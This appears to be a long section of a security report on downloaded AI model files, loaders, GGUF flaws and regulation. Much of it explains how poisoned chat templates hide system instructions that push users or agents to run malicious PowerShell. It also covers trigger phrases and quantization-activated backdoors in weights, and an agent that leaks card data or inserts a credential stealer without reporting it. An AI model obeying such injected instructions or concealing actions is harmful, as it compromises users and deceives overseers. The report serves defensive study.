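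Model files offer attackers both kinds of route. Opening a pickle file without restrictions is much like plugging in a USB drive with AutoRun, so PyTorch's default restrictions on pickle should produce a lasting gain if they are sound. The trust_remote_code option is more like the old macro button. It is off by default, but a model's page can include instructions to turn it on, and developers are used to seeing these on the pages of genuine models. If loaders become safer, more attacks on people who download models will probably depend on someone running a command, as the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 did.

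### Rules for programs from unknown developers

Operating systems also have defaults for programs whose maker they can't identify. They differ mainly in how much effort it takes to override them.

| System | What happens by default | How a user can override it | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, with SmartScreen | Warns about downloaded programs it doesn't recognise | Two clicks, "More info" and "Run anyway" | None of importance |
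| Windows 11, with Smart App Control on | Blocks programs that are neither known to be safe nor validly signed | Only by turning the whole feature off | In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a way to turn it back on without reinstalling Windows |
| macOS | Blocks downloaded programs unless a registered developer signed them and Apple scanned them | Open the system settings, choose "Open Anyway" and enter a password | Since September 2024, a quicker override from the program's icon no longer works |
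| Android | Asks before letting an app, such as a browser, install other apps | Change one setting for that app | Google planned to require apps to come from verified developers, starting in four countries in September 2026 |

SmartScreen's override is about as easy to use as the old macro button. Apple's is deliberately slower, although a malicious website can still list the steps. Smart App Control makes no exceptions for individual programs, so a user who wants to run one blocked program has to turn it off entirely. Microsoft originally let people turn it back on only by reinstalling Windows, so a decision made for one program could last for years.

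Google's plan to register Android developers shows how a vendor can make an override harder to exploit without removing it. Android apps already need a signature, but until now developers could create a signing key anonymously. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register and prove their identity, first in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and later worldwide. After objections, it promised a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps. Under the version it described in March 2026, users must first confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. A scammer who can talk someone through a settings menu over the phone has more trouble keeping them persuaded for a day.

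The registration rule also makes open publishing harder. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, said in September 2025 that the rule would end its project, because it can't register other people's apps in their names.

None of these rules covers the teacher's models, because the rules apply to programs and the operating system treats a GGUF file as a document that LM Studio opens. The system may check LM Studio when she installs it, but it doesn't check any of the 50 models she opens afterwards. It usually doesn't check Python files that come with a model either, because the program it checks is the Python interpreter, which it has already approved. A default for model files therefore has to come from the runtime or the hub.

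Even for programs, these rules cover less than a careful user would check. A strict default could have stopped the unsigned JDownloader installers of May 2026, but it might not have stopped those signed in another company's name, because the system has no information about which company the user expected.

### Secure by design

Governments have begun to ask vendors for safer defaults in software generally. In April 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, published guidance on software that is "secure by design". The agencies asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to sell products that are secure out of the box, at no extra charge. Vendors often publish "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer should change to make a product secure. The agencies wanted vendors to ship the secure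 settings and publish "loosening guides" instead, which explain the risk of changing each one.

CISA and a larger group of partners expanded the guidance in October 2023 and said that it also applies to companies that make AI software and models. To follow it, a runtime's developers would leave custom code and unrestricted pickle loading off by default and explain the risks of turning them on. A model publisher would release weights in a format that can't run code. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't mention particular model formats or set rules for hubs.

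The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then have a "secure by default configuration", unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a custom-made product. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, manufacturers must turn them on by default and give users an easy way to turn them off. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

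The act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, because a hobbyist who gives software away can't take on a manufacturer's duties. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects meant for commercial use are classed separately as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines.

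The act would probably apply to a company that supplies a runtime commercially, even if the program is free to download. LM Studio is not open source, so its maker couldn't rely on the open-source exemption. Volunteers who maintain a runtime without making money from it would be exempt. The act doesn't define a secure default for opening a model, so a company would have to work one out from its own risk assessment.

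How the act applies to model publishers is less clear. It defines software as computer code, which seems to include a chat template or a Python file, but it is unclear whether a file of weights counts. A hobbyist who uploads a converted model for free probably has no duties either way. Hubs may also have few duties because, according to the act's preamble, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't amount to putting it on the market. A hub that sells access to models or software of its own could have duties for those products.

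Companies that build a downloaded model into a product they sell have the clearest duty. The act requires manufacturers to take care that other people's components, including free and open-source ones, don't make the product insecure. If a school buys an application that contains a model made by someone else, the company selling it, rather than the teachers using it, has to find out whether that model is safe to include.

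## Whether safe formats and loaders keep their promise

A model loader's safe default protects people only if it can open the files they want and is as safe as its makers say. Loaders often don't meet both conditions. Some popular models don't open under PyTorch's restrictions on pickle, and researchers have found ways for a file to run code despite settings meant to prevent it.

### How many popular models still use pickle

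From January 2023 to March 2025, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of the 16,661 repositories that met this threshold contained pickle files, two and a half years after Hugging Face released safetensors.

Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but not everyone who downloads from them opens a pickle, because the Transformers library loads safetensors when it can. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

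Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929, or 9.3 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Kellas and colleagues, who also counted older models, which can stay popular for years. Even so, most publishers of popular new models seem to have stopped using pickle. Models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM are among the 929 exceptions, the most popular of which has 7.2 million downloads a month.

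The use of GGUF is growing quickly. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) counted 177,691 GGUF models on Hugging Face in May 2026, and the scan Faisal reported found 226,310 repositories with GGUF files that November.

### Models that PyTorch's restriction blocks

PyTorch introduced restricted loading as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. To find out how many models it would block, Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle files. They were able to list the functions that the files call, without running them, for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of these, or 15.4 percent, at least one file called a function that isn't on PyTorch's approved list. Many of the functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

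Developers who want to use one of these models can add the missing functions to the approved list, if they can work out which ones are harmless. They can also turn the restriction off, and sometimes a library does this automatically. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns it off when loading its own models because they wouldn't open otherwise. One of these models, which identifies names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Developers who update PyTorch to get the safer default may not know that Flair still loads this model without it.

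Hugging Face's scanner marks some of that model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues found that the model was harmless by reading its instructions and then flair's source code. They point out that this is too much work for every user to do for every model.

### Deriving a list from the library's code

The tool PickleBall automates much of this work. A harmless pickle file should call only the functions needed to rebuild its model, and the source code of the library that made the model shows which functions those are. PickleBall uses this code to write a separate approved list for each library.

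PickleBall begins its list of approved functions and classes with the class that defines the library's models. If the class names a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall approves that function and examines the kinds of data it takes. Otherwise, it approves the class and examines its variants and the parts it contains. It repeats this for each new part until it finds no more. If a model consists of layers that contain arrays, the list will include the layers and the function that rebuilds an array, but not the function that runs system commands, because no part of the model needs it.

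PickleBall produces two lists, one of everything a file may refer to and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. A modified Python pickle interpreter enforces them. If a file refers to something that isn't on the first list, the interpreter substitutes an empty placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it. This lets people open models that contain leftover training details that aren't needed to run the model.

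Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, and compared it with three other tools.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models allowed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan, a scanner | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer, a scanner | 44 | 252 (100%) |

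All 95 harmless models that PyTorch blocked came from flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. PickleBall opened 46 of them. It failed on most of the YOLO models, largely because their files refer to the library's components by inconsistent names. If the sample is typical, the maintainers of a few libraries could solve much of the compatibility problem by changing how they save models.

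PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a library's lists, and loading a model with them typically took less than 2 percent longer. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models also calls for some caution, because nobody had designed those models to get past it. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no attack that did.

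PyTorch's restriction also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it has had serious flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a file could run commands despite the restriction. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described restricted loading as safe. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6, which also made the restriction the default. The people at risk were therefore those who had chosen to turn the restriction on but hadn't updated. The 2026 flaw in Sharma's slides shows that the problem can recur.

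### Six ways past "safe" loading

Digregorio and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, looked for flaws in Keras and Skops, two loaders that are advertised as safe but can still rebuild a complete model. Keras has a safe_mode setting that is on by default. Skops, a library from Hugging Face, saves models made with scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Both describe models in JSON instead of pickle. The researchers read the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run an attacker's code as it loaded.

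A Keras file lists a model's layers and names the Python class for each. The loader imported whatever the file named and barely checked whether it was a layer. A file could name the Python function that starts other programs, and the loader would call it with arguments from the file. Keras's developers then restricted imports to approved modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers responded by building an attack from Keras's own functions. Their file made the loader call one function that turned safe mode off and another that loaded a model, which could then run any code.

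One flaw in Skops was that the function it checked could differ from the one it loaded. A file gave a module name and a function name. Skops checked the two together, but then ignored the module name and took the function from a fixed module called "operator". An attacker could therefore write a harmless-looking module name and still get a function able to call any other. Bratus and colleagues had warned about two programs reading the same file differently, and the same problem can occur between two parts of one program.

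Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers also uploaded a test file for each one to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see whether its scanners would catch attacks that the loaders missed.

| Loader | Flaw | Fixed in | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | Accepted almost any Python function as a layer | 3.9 | Unsafe |
| Keras | Let a file use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier | None, because one scan never finished |
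| Keras | Ignored safe mode when opening an older file format | 3.11.3 | Unsafe |
| Skops | Checked an object's stated type but not what the file took from it | 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops | Checked a module's name and then ignored it | 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops | Opened pickle files without warning when preparing a model's description page | 0.13.0 | Unsafe |

Two of the attacks were labeled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported Skops files. Hugging Face's import scan relied on file extensions, so it flagged a malicious pickle with the extension ".pkl" but passed the same file with the extension ".skops". Other scanners flagged harmless Keras models for containing a type of layer that can hold code.

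All six flaws now have fixes, but many people may not have installed them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

When the researchers reported that Keras ignored safe mode for older files, Google's security team said that it no longer considered the setting a security boundary and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Keras's developers fixed the flaw anyway. Google's comparison is fair for Keras, whose files specify which Python objects the loader should build. It fits safetensors much less well, because the safetensors loader never looks up a function by name. Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF for future research, so their study is evidence that using JSON doesn't guarantee safety, but not evidence against formats that hold little except numbers.

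### Confidence in a setting called "safe"

The Milan researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Most specialised in machine learning and nine in cybersecurity. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be using each of four short programs to load a shared model. The researchers didn't tell them the survey was about security.

| Setting | Average comfort | People worried about code execution |
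|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

PyTorch's weights_only setting restricts loading. People were right to prefer having both weights_only and safe mode on, but safe mode had exploitable flaws, so more than eight of them had reason to worry.

The survey can't show how much of this confidence came from the name, because nobody saw the same setting under a different one. PyTorch's restricted loading also requires users to get the code for the model's design separately, which may have worried some of them. The answers for the settings when off are more revealing, because both then let a file run any code, yet 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. Turning off "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while turning off "weights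 only" sounds like getting a more complete model. If the names explain the difference, the word "safe" makes people too confident when a setting is on but suitably wary when it is off.

Developers could choose names that warn people of the danger without promising anything. Skops's developers did this when they fixed the last of the six flaws, and the library now opens a pickle for a description page only if the user turns on an option called allow_pickle.

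### Memory errors in GGUF readers

A GGUF file can't tell the loader which Python functions to call, but a carefully constructed one can still take over the program if the loader reserves too little memory. The loader reads how many arrays the file contains and how large they are, reserves memory for them, and copies the data in. If the data doesn't fit, it can overwrite adjacent memory, which sometimes holds information that controls what the program does next.

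*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) counted six memory errors in software that reads model files and noted that they also affect "ostensibly safe" formats. Its example is a 2024 flaw in the GGUF reader that llama.cpp uses, which mishandled a corrupted file when it couldn't get enough memory. Public databases of software flaws have listed several more since then.

| Made public | Program | Error | Fix |
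|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | llama.cpp | A miscalculated size lets a file read and write outside the reserved memory | Fixed, but incompletely |
| March 2026 | llama.cpp | A similar miscalculation lets a file write at least 528 bytes too many | Build 8146 |
| March 2026 | llama.cpp | An impossibly large array appears to need only a few megabytes | Build 7824 |
| May 2026 | Ollama | The program reads past the end of an array and copies what it finds into a new model | Version 0.17.1 |

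OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records the first flaw. The fix "overlooked some areas", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a record in the US government's database. The remaining error became public eight months later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes the other March flaw and says it could let a file run code.

All three llama.cpp flaws in the table are overflows, like the one Trail of Bits found in safetensors in 2023. They are more dangerous in llama.cpp because it is written in C++, which, unlike the Rust used in safetensors, usually doesn't stop a program that reaches outside its memory.

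The Ollama flaw threatens a different group, the people who run or use Ollama servers that are open to the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker could send a malformed GGUF file to someone else's Ollama server and have the server convert it. The converted file could contain passwords for other services or parts of other users' conversations, and the attacker could tell Ollama to upload it to a site they controlled. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security firm that found the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet. The flaw put their owners at risk even if they had only downloaded genuine models, but it did not affect the teacher with LM Studio.

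*Security Advisory* (2026), an anonymous post to the oss-security mailing list, lists six more possible weaknesses in GGUF readers. It proposes a fix for each but doesn't mention any release that includes one. The weakness it rates as critical affects only 32-bit systems, which few people use to run language models.

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested llama.cpp's GGUF reader with fuzz testing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for errors. They gave the reader more than 12 million altered files over 24 hours and saw no crashes or memory errors. It also rejected every file they had deliberately malformed. They caution that the test covered only some of the possible files.

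Loading did better than any other part of the software in their study. Llama.cpp left copies of users' prompts in memory after answering them, and a flaw let one user of a shared server restore another's saved conversation. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 15 flaws in vLLM and SGLang, two server runtimes, by sending them many requests at once. None of these problems requires a malicious model file, so a runtime can be insecure even if its loader handles every file correctly.

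### What made images safer to open

Image decoders have had the same kinds of flaw, sometimes with worse results. In 2021, attackers installed spyware on iPhones by sending a file disguised as a GIF. It exploited an overflow in the decoder for JBIG2, an old format for scanned documents. Google researchers who analyzed the attack found that it used the format's operations for combining black and white pixels to build a small computer inside the decoder, so Bratus and colleagues' description of inputs as programs was almost literally true of this file.

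The 2023 flaw in WebP let an image make the decoder write past the end of a table used for decompression. Google had run fuzz tests on that library for years without finding the flaw. Fuzz testing has exposed thousands of flaws in other software, but this case shows why a day of testing that finds no flaws can't establish that GGUF readers are safe.

Programming languages that prevent memory errors offer more lasting protection. Google has replaced Chrome's PNG decoder with one written in Rust. It also reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in such languages. Even so, the code behind Ollama's flaw is in Go, which normally stops a program from reading outside its memory but lets programmers bypass the check, which they usually do to gain speed.

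Isolation limits the damage from the flaws that remain. Chrome decodes images in a process that can't open the user's documents, so an attacker who takes over the decoder needs a second flaw to get further. After the 2021 attack, Apple moved the decoding of GIFs into an isolated part of its messaging software.

Model runtimes could adopt all of these measures. Developers could rewrite in Rust the code that reads a GGUF file's description, without touching the much larger body of code that does the model's calculations. Isolating a model is harder than isolating an image decoder because the model needs a lot of memory and usually the graphics processor, whose own software may have flaws. But a model that only chats doesn't need the user's documents or the network, so a runtime could load and run it in a process that can read one model file and exchange text with the chat window.

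Browsers also update themselves, usually without the user noticing. When llama.cpp's developers fix a flaw, the teacher is protected only after LM Studio's developers release an update that includes the fix and she installs it.

### AI tools that search for flaws

AI is making memory errors easier to find. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) describes fuzz tests, steered by a language model, that found flaws in libraries such as libming, which handles Flash animations. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that even small models running on ordinary graphics processors can find memory errors at scale. If ordinary hardware is enough, both llama.cpp's volunteers and people who want to attack its users can run these searches.

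Defenders have some advantages with model loaders. The code that reads a file is small compared with the rest of a runtime, and its developers can search each new version for flaws before releasing it. They also know which flaws they have just fixed and can look for similar ones. A tool that checked every similar calculation after the July 2025 fix might have found the one that stayed broken for another eight months. Developers who find a flaw first can fix it before attackers hear of it. Llama.cpp's developers released build 7824 at least 12 days before the flaw it fixed became public.

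However, attackers can compare the code before and after a fix to find the flaw, then use AI to work out an attack on people who haven't updated. AI tools also produce reports of flaws faster than volunteers can check them, and some reports will be wrong.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly fixes reach users. AI should help defenders of a small loader inside a program that updates itself, because each fix reaches nearly everyone. It does little for people who still install a 2023 version of Keras, because the flaws in that version are public and will always be there.

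### Models that bring their own code

Even a perfect loader can't protect someone who runs code supplied with a model. Siddiq and colleagues found that the number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new families of models, then fell to 1,258 by August. The need for custom code seems to rise and fall as publishers adapt new designs.

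The researchers examined this code with four automatic tools. Bandit flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for a minor error-checking habit, and Semgrep flagged 4.6 percent, mainly for unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle. A search for patterns typical of malware matched 7 percent, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D drawing format. The researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in these results, which suggests that the custom code in their sample was often careless but rarely, if ever, malicious. They collected the sample before the fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026, which used custom code to install mining software.

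None of the five hubs in the study fully isolates custom code while a model loads. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution themselves, which is practical because the hub has only 16 repositories.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about trust_remote_code or the equivalent option on PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought that turning the option on only let the library read information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision and believed that doing one automatically did the other. Developers who understood the option sometimes avoided it by copying a model's files and editing them by hand, but then had to maintain the copy themselves. Others asked the library's developers to add the model's code to the library so that nobody would need the option.

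### What a trusted program can promise

A trusted program can't make a model file safe to open if the model needs its own code. Protection is also unreliable in loaders such as Keras's, which have to decide which Python objects a file may build, because developers have repeatedly missed harmful ones. PyTorch's restriction and PickleBall make old pickle files much less dangerous, but a developer should still use an isolated machine to open one from a stranger.

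If a file can supply only numbers, settings and a template that produces text, a well-maintained program can make opening it about as safe as opening a photograph. The flaws in GGUF readers are consistent with this, because they were mistakes that developers could fix without removing features that users need, whereas pickle's danger comes from the feature that made it useful. Many runtimes have yet to reach that standard. The program has to update itself, and it should confine the loader so that the next mistake exposes as little as possible.

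This version of the argument is nearly enough for the teacher. She can open GGUF files from strangers without checking them, as long as she keeps LM Studio up to date. The five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 support this, since opening them wasn't enough to infect a computer.

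## Whether a safely opened model can still cause harm

A loader can work as its developers promised and still open a model that works against its user. The people behind the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 relied on this. Runtimes opened the files without trouble, and the attack began only when someone started chatting with a model.

### Two accounts and five models

The account Mir2k published two of the models, which had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted. The account timdedid published the other three, which had the remaining 482. The total kept rising after Düzgün's report appeared on 27 November, and Faisal puts it at 2,807 the next day.

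Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had an 11-megabyte Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that runtimes don't read. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The chat templates were still harmless, so anyone who read them then would have found nothing wrong.

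On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones added a system message, an instruction that the model treats as coming from whoever set it up. The message didn't appear in the chat window, and it told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows program that runs typed commands. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, the command found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. ThreatRoundup reports that the first version of the command looked for the model in only one place, and that Mir2k soon replaced it with one that searched all the user's folders.

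This is ClickFix with a chatbot instead of a web page, and people may be more willing to trust a chatbot they installed themselves. Anyone who downloaded the models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the message that led users to start it.

The timdedid models were three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised to people who work in security. Their template checked the user's message for the words "What is", a phrase almost anyone would type within a few questions. If the phrase was there, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. KIberblick notes that the attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands.

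At most steps, somebody other than the user could have stopped these attacks.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k uploads files with a program behind the weights | Hugging Face | Reject GGUF files that continue after the last array |
| Someone chooses one of the models | The user | Notice that the account is new and has 12 empty repositories |
| The runtime opens the file | The runtime's developers | Refuse files with extra data, as the safetensors loader does |
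| Mir2k replaces the templates | Hugging Face | Hold changed templates for review |
| A template adds hidden instructions | The runtime's developers | Use their own template, or show what the file's template adds |
| A Mir2k model asks the user to run a command | The user | Ignore the request |
| The hidden program starts | Microsoft | Block unknown programs, as Smart App Control does when it is on |
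| A timdedid model tells an agent to run a script | The agent's developers | Give the agent no access to PowerShell, or ask the user first |

Hugging Face had the first chance to catch the problem, but KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, and a model of that size is normally larger than 2 gigabytes even after quantization.

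Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and extra data. *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that it can check a model on Hugging Face without downloading the whole file. A hub or a runtime could run it automatically, but an individual user would have to download another unfamiliar tool. KIberblick noted that the tool's repository was only two days old and advised people to read the code first and run it in isolation.

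### Attacks that need no flaw in the loader

In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran chat templates without restrictions, so a template could take over the computer. The developers fixed this by limiting what templates can do. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fix doesn't help against a template that only adds instructions for the model. Adding text is a template's normal job, and the model responds to the added instructions as it learned to respond to a system message, so there is no bug in the loader to fix.

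Some of these researchers work at Pillar Security, which first described the method in July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. For the later study, the researchers added fewer than ten lines to each model's template. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template put the attacker's instruction ahead of all others. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original.

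Researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. One trigger phrase, "please answer precisely", made the template insert an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model normally answered "priest", but with the trigger it answered "doctor" just as fluently. Another phrase, "include references if relevant", made the models add the attacker's link to their replies.

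The researchers also tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often an attacker can divert an agent during tasks such as banking and booking travel.

| Measure | Without the attack | With the poisoned template and its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with the attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
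| Replies with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent diverted, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% |
| Agent diverted, Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% |
| Agent diverted, Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% |

Factual accuracy changed little when the trigger phrase was used with a clean template, or when the poisoned template was used without the phrase. A buyer who tested the model thoroughly but never typed the phrase would therefore see nothing unusual. The attack worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four run the template before they do anything else.

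In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its reasoning limit before acting, so its lower rate isn't clearly a sign of caution. The models that followed instructions better were also easier to attack, although the study doesn't prove that one caused the other. Newer models may be more likely to treat odd system messages as suspicious, but they also tend to follow instructions more closely.

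Two demonstrations used popular, unmodified agent programs. In one, an agent bought two items from a mock online shop. The appearance of a checkout form triggered the attack, so the user didn't have to type anything special. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so, but also inserted a script that stole login details from anyone who opened the finished application. Its summary didn't mention the script.

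The defences built into these benchmarks did little, because they look for malicious text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions. On a second benchmark, one of these defences reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners finished without a warning. They reported their findings to Hugging Face and LM Studio before publishing, but neither company committed to a fix.

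### A trigger hidden in the weights

An attacker can also train the harmful behaviour into the model without changing the template. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, but agrees with them if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

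This is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger in this example is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a tester would need about six billion billion attempts to try every combination. The trigger can also be a topic or a natural turn of phrase instead of a fixed string. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that such triggers are harder to detect, and that backdoors can survive the further training that developers use to make a model safe.

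A matching checksum, a valid signature and a safe file format can't rule out a backdoor. The backdoor consists only of numbers in the model's weights, and these may be exactly the weights the publisher released and signed.

Testing the original model may not help people like the teacher either, because they use converted copies. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack on the conversion to GGUF. Quantization rounds the weights, so many slightly different models turn into the same compressed file. If it rounded to one decimal place, for example, 0.31 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model, work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and adjust the weights within those limits so that the full-precision version behaves well. The harmful behaviour returns when somebody compresses the model, even if they do so honestly and correctly.

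The attack worked on three language models and nine kinds of GGUF compression. The compressed models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the originals. Repeating a conversion and comparing the bytes, as Liu and Tsai did, would not expose this attack, because the conversion itself is faithful.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

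Their first method works on any such model and uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether fine details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the secret key, so the bank could test the model for years without triggering the changed answer. This guarantee applies to testers who can only give the model inputs and read its answers. Anyone who downloads the model also has its weights, and might notice the added signature check by examining them.

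The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Training normally starts from random numbers. The company follows the usual procedure but chooses starting numbers that contain a secret pattern and look random to anyone else. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. For one kind of model, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to problems used in modern encryption. For another, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

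The proof therefore assumes that these problems are hard, which nobody has proved. It also covers only models that sort inputs into categories, and the second method applies only to two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Neither type resembles the large language model on the teacher's laptop. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the method for one of these types into code.

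Khilar describes later proofs that extend the result to image-recognition models and, for one class of deeper networks, to testers with unlimited computing power. These proofs all assume that the attacker constructs the weights mathematically. An attacker who instead trains a model on poisoned examples may be easier to catch. Khilar summarises Kaneko's argument that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, an investigator with the weights can in principle work out what the model learned. For language models, it is still not known whether a determined attacker can always hide the trigger or a determined investigator can always find it.

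Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. They showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive brief retraining. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

### How well detection works

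In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for backdoors. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. It lets a model produce text without a prompt, looks for fragments that may have leaked from those examples, and tests whether they work as triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code.

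These are strong results for a method that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Malicious models appear to be so rare on Hugging Face that most of such a scanner's warnings there would be false. The tested models also had at most 14 billion weights.

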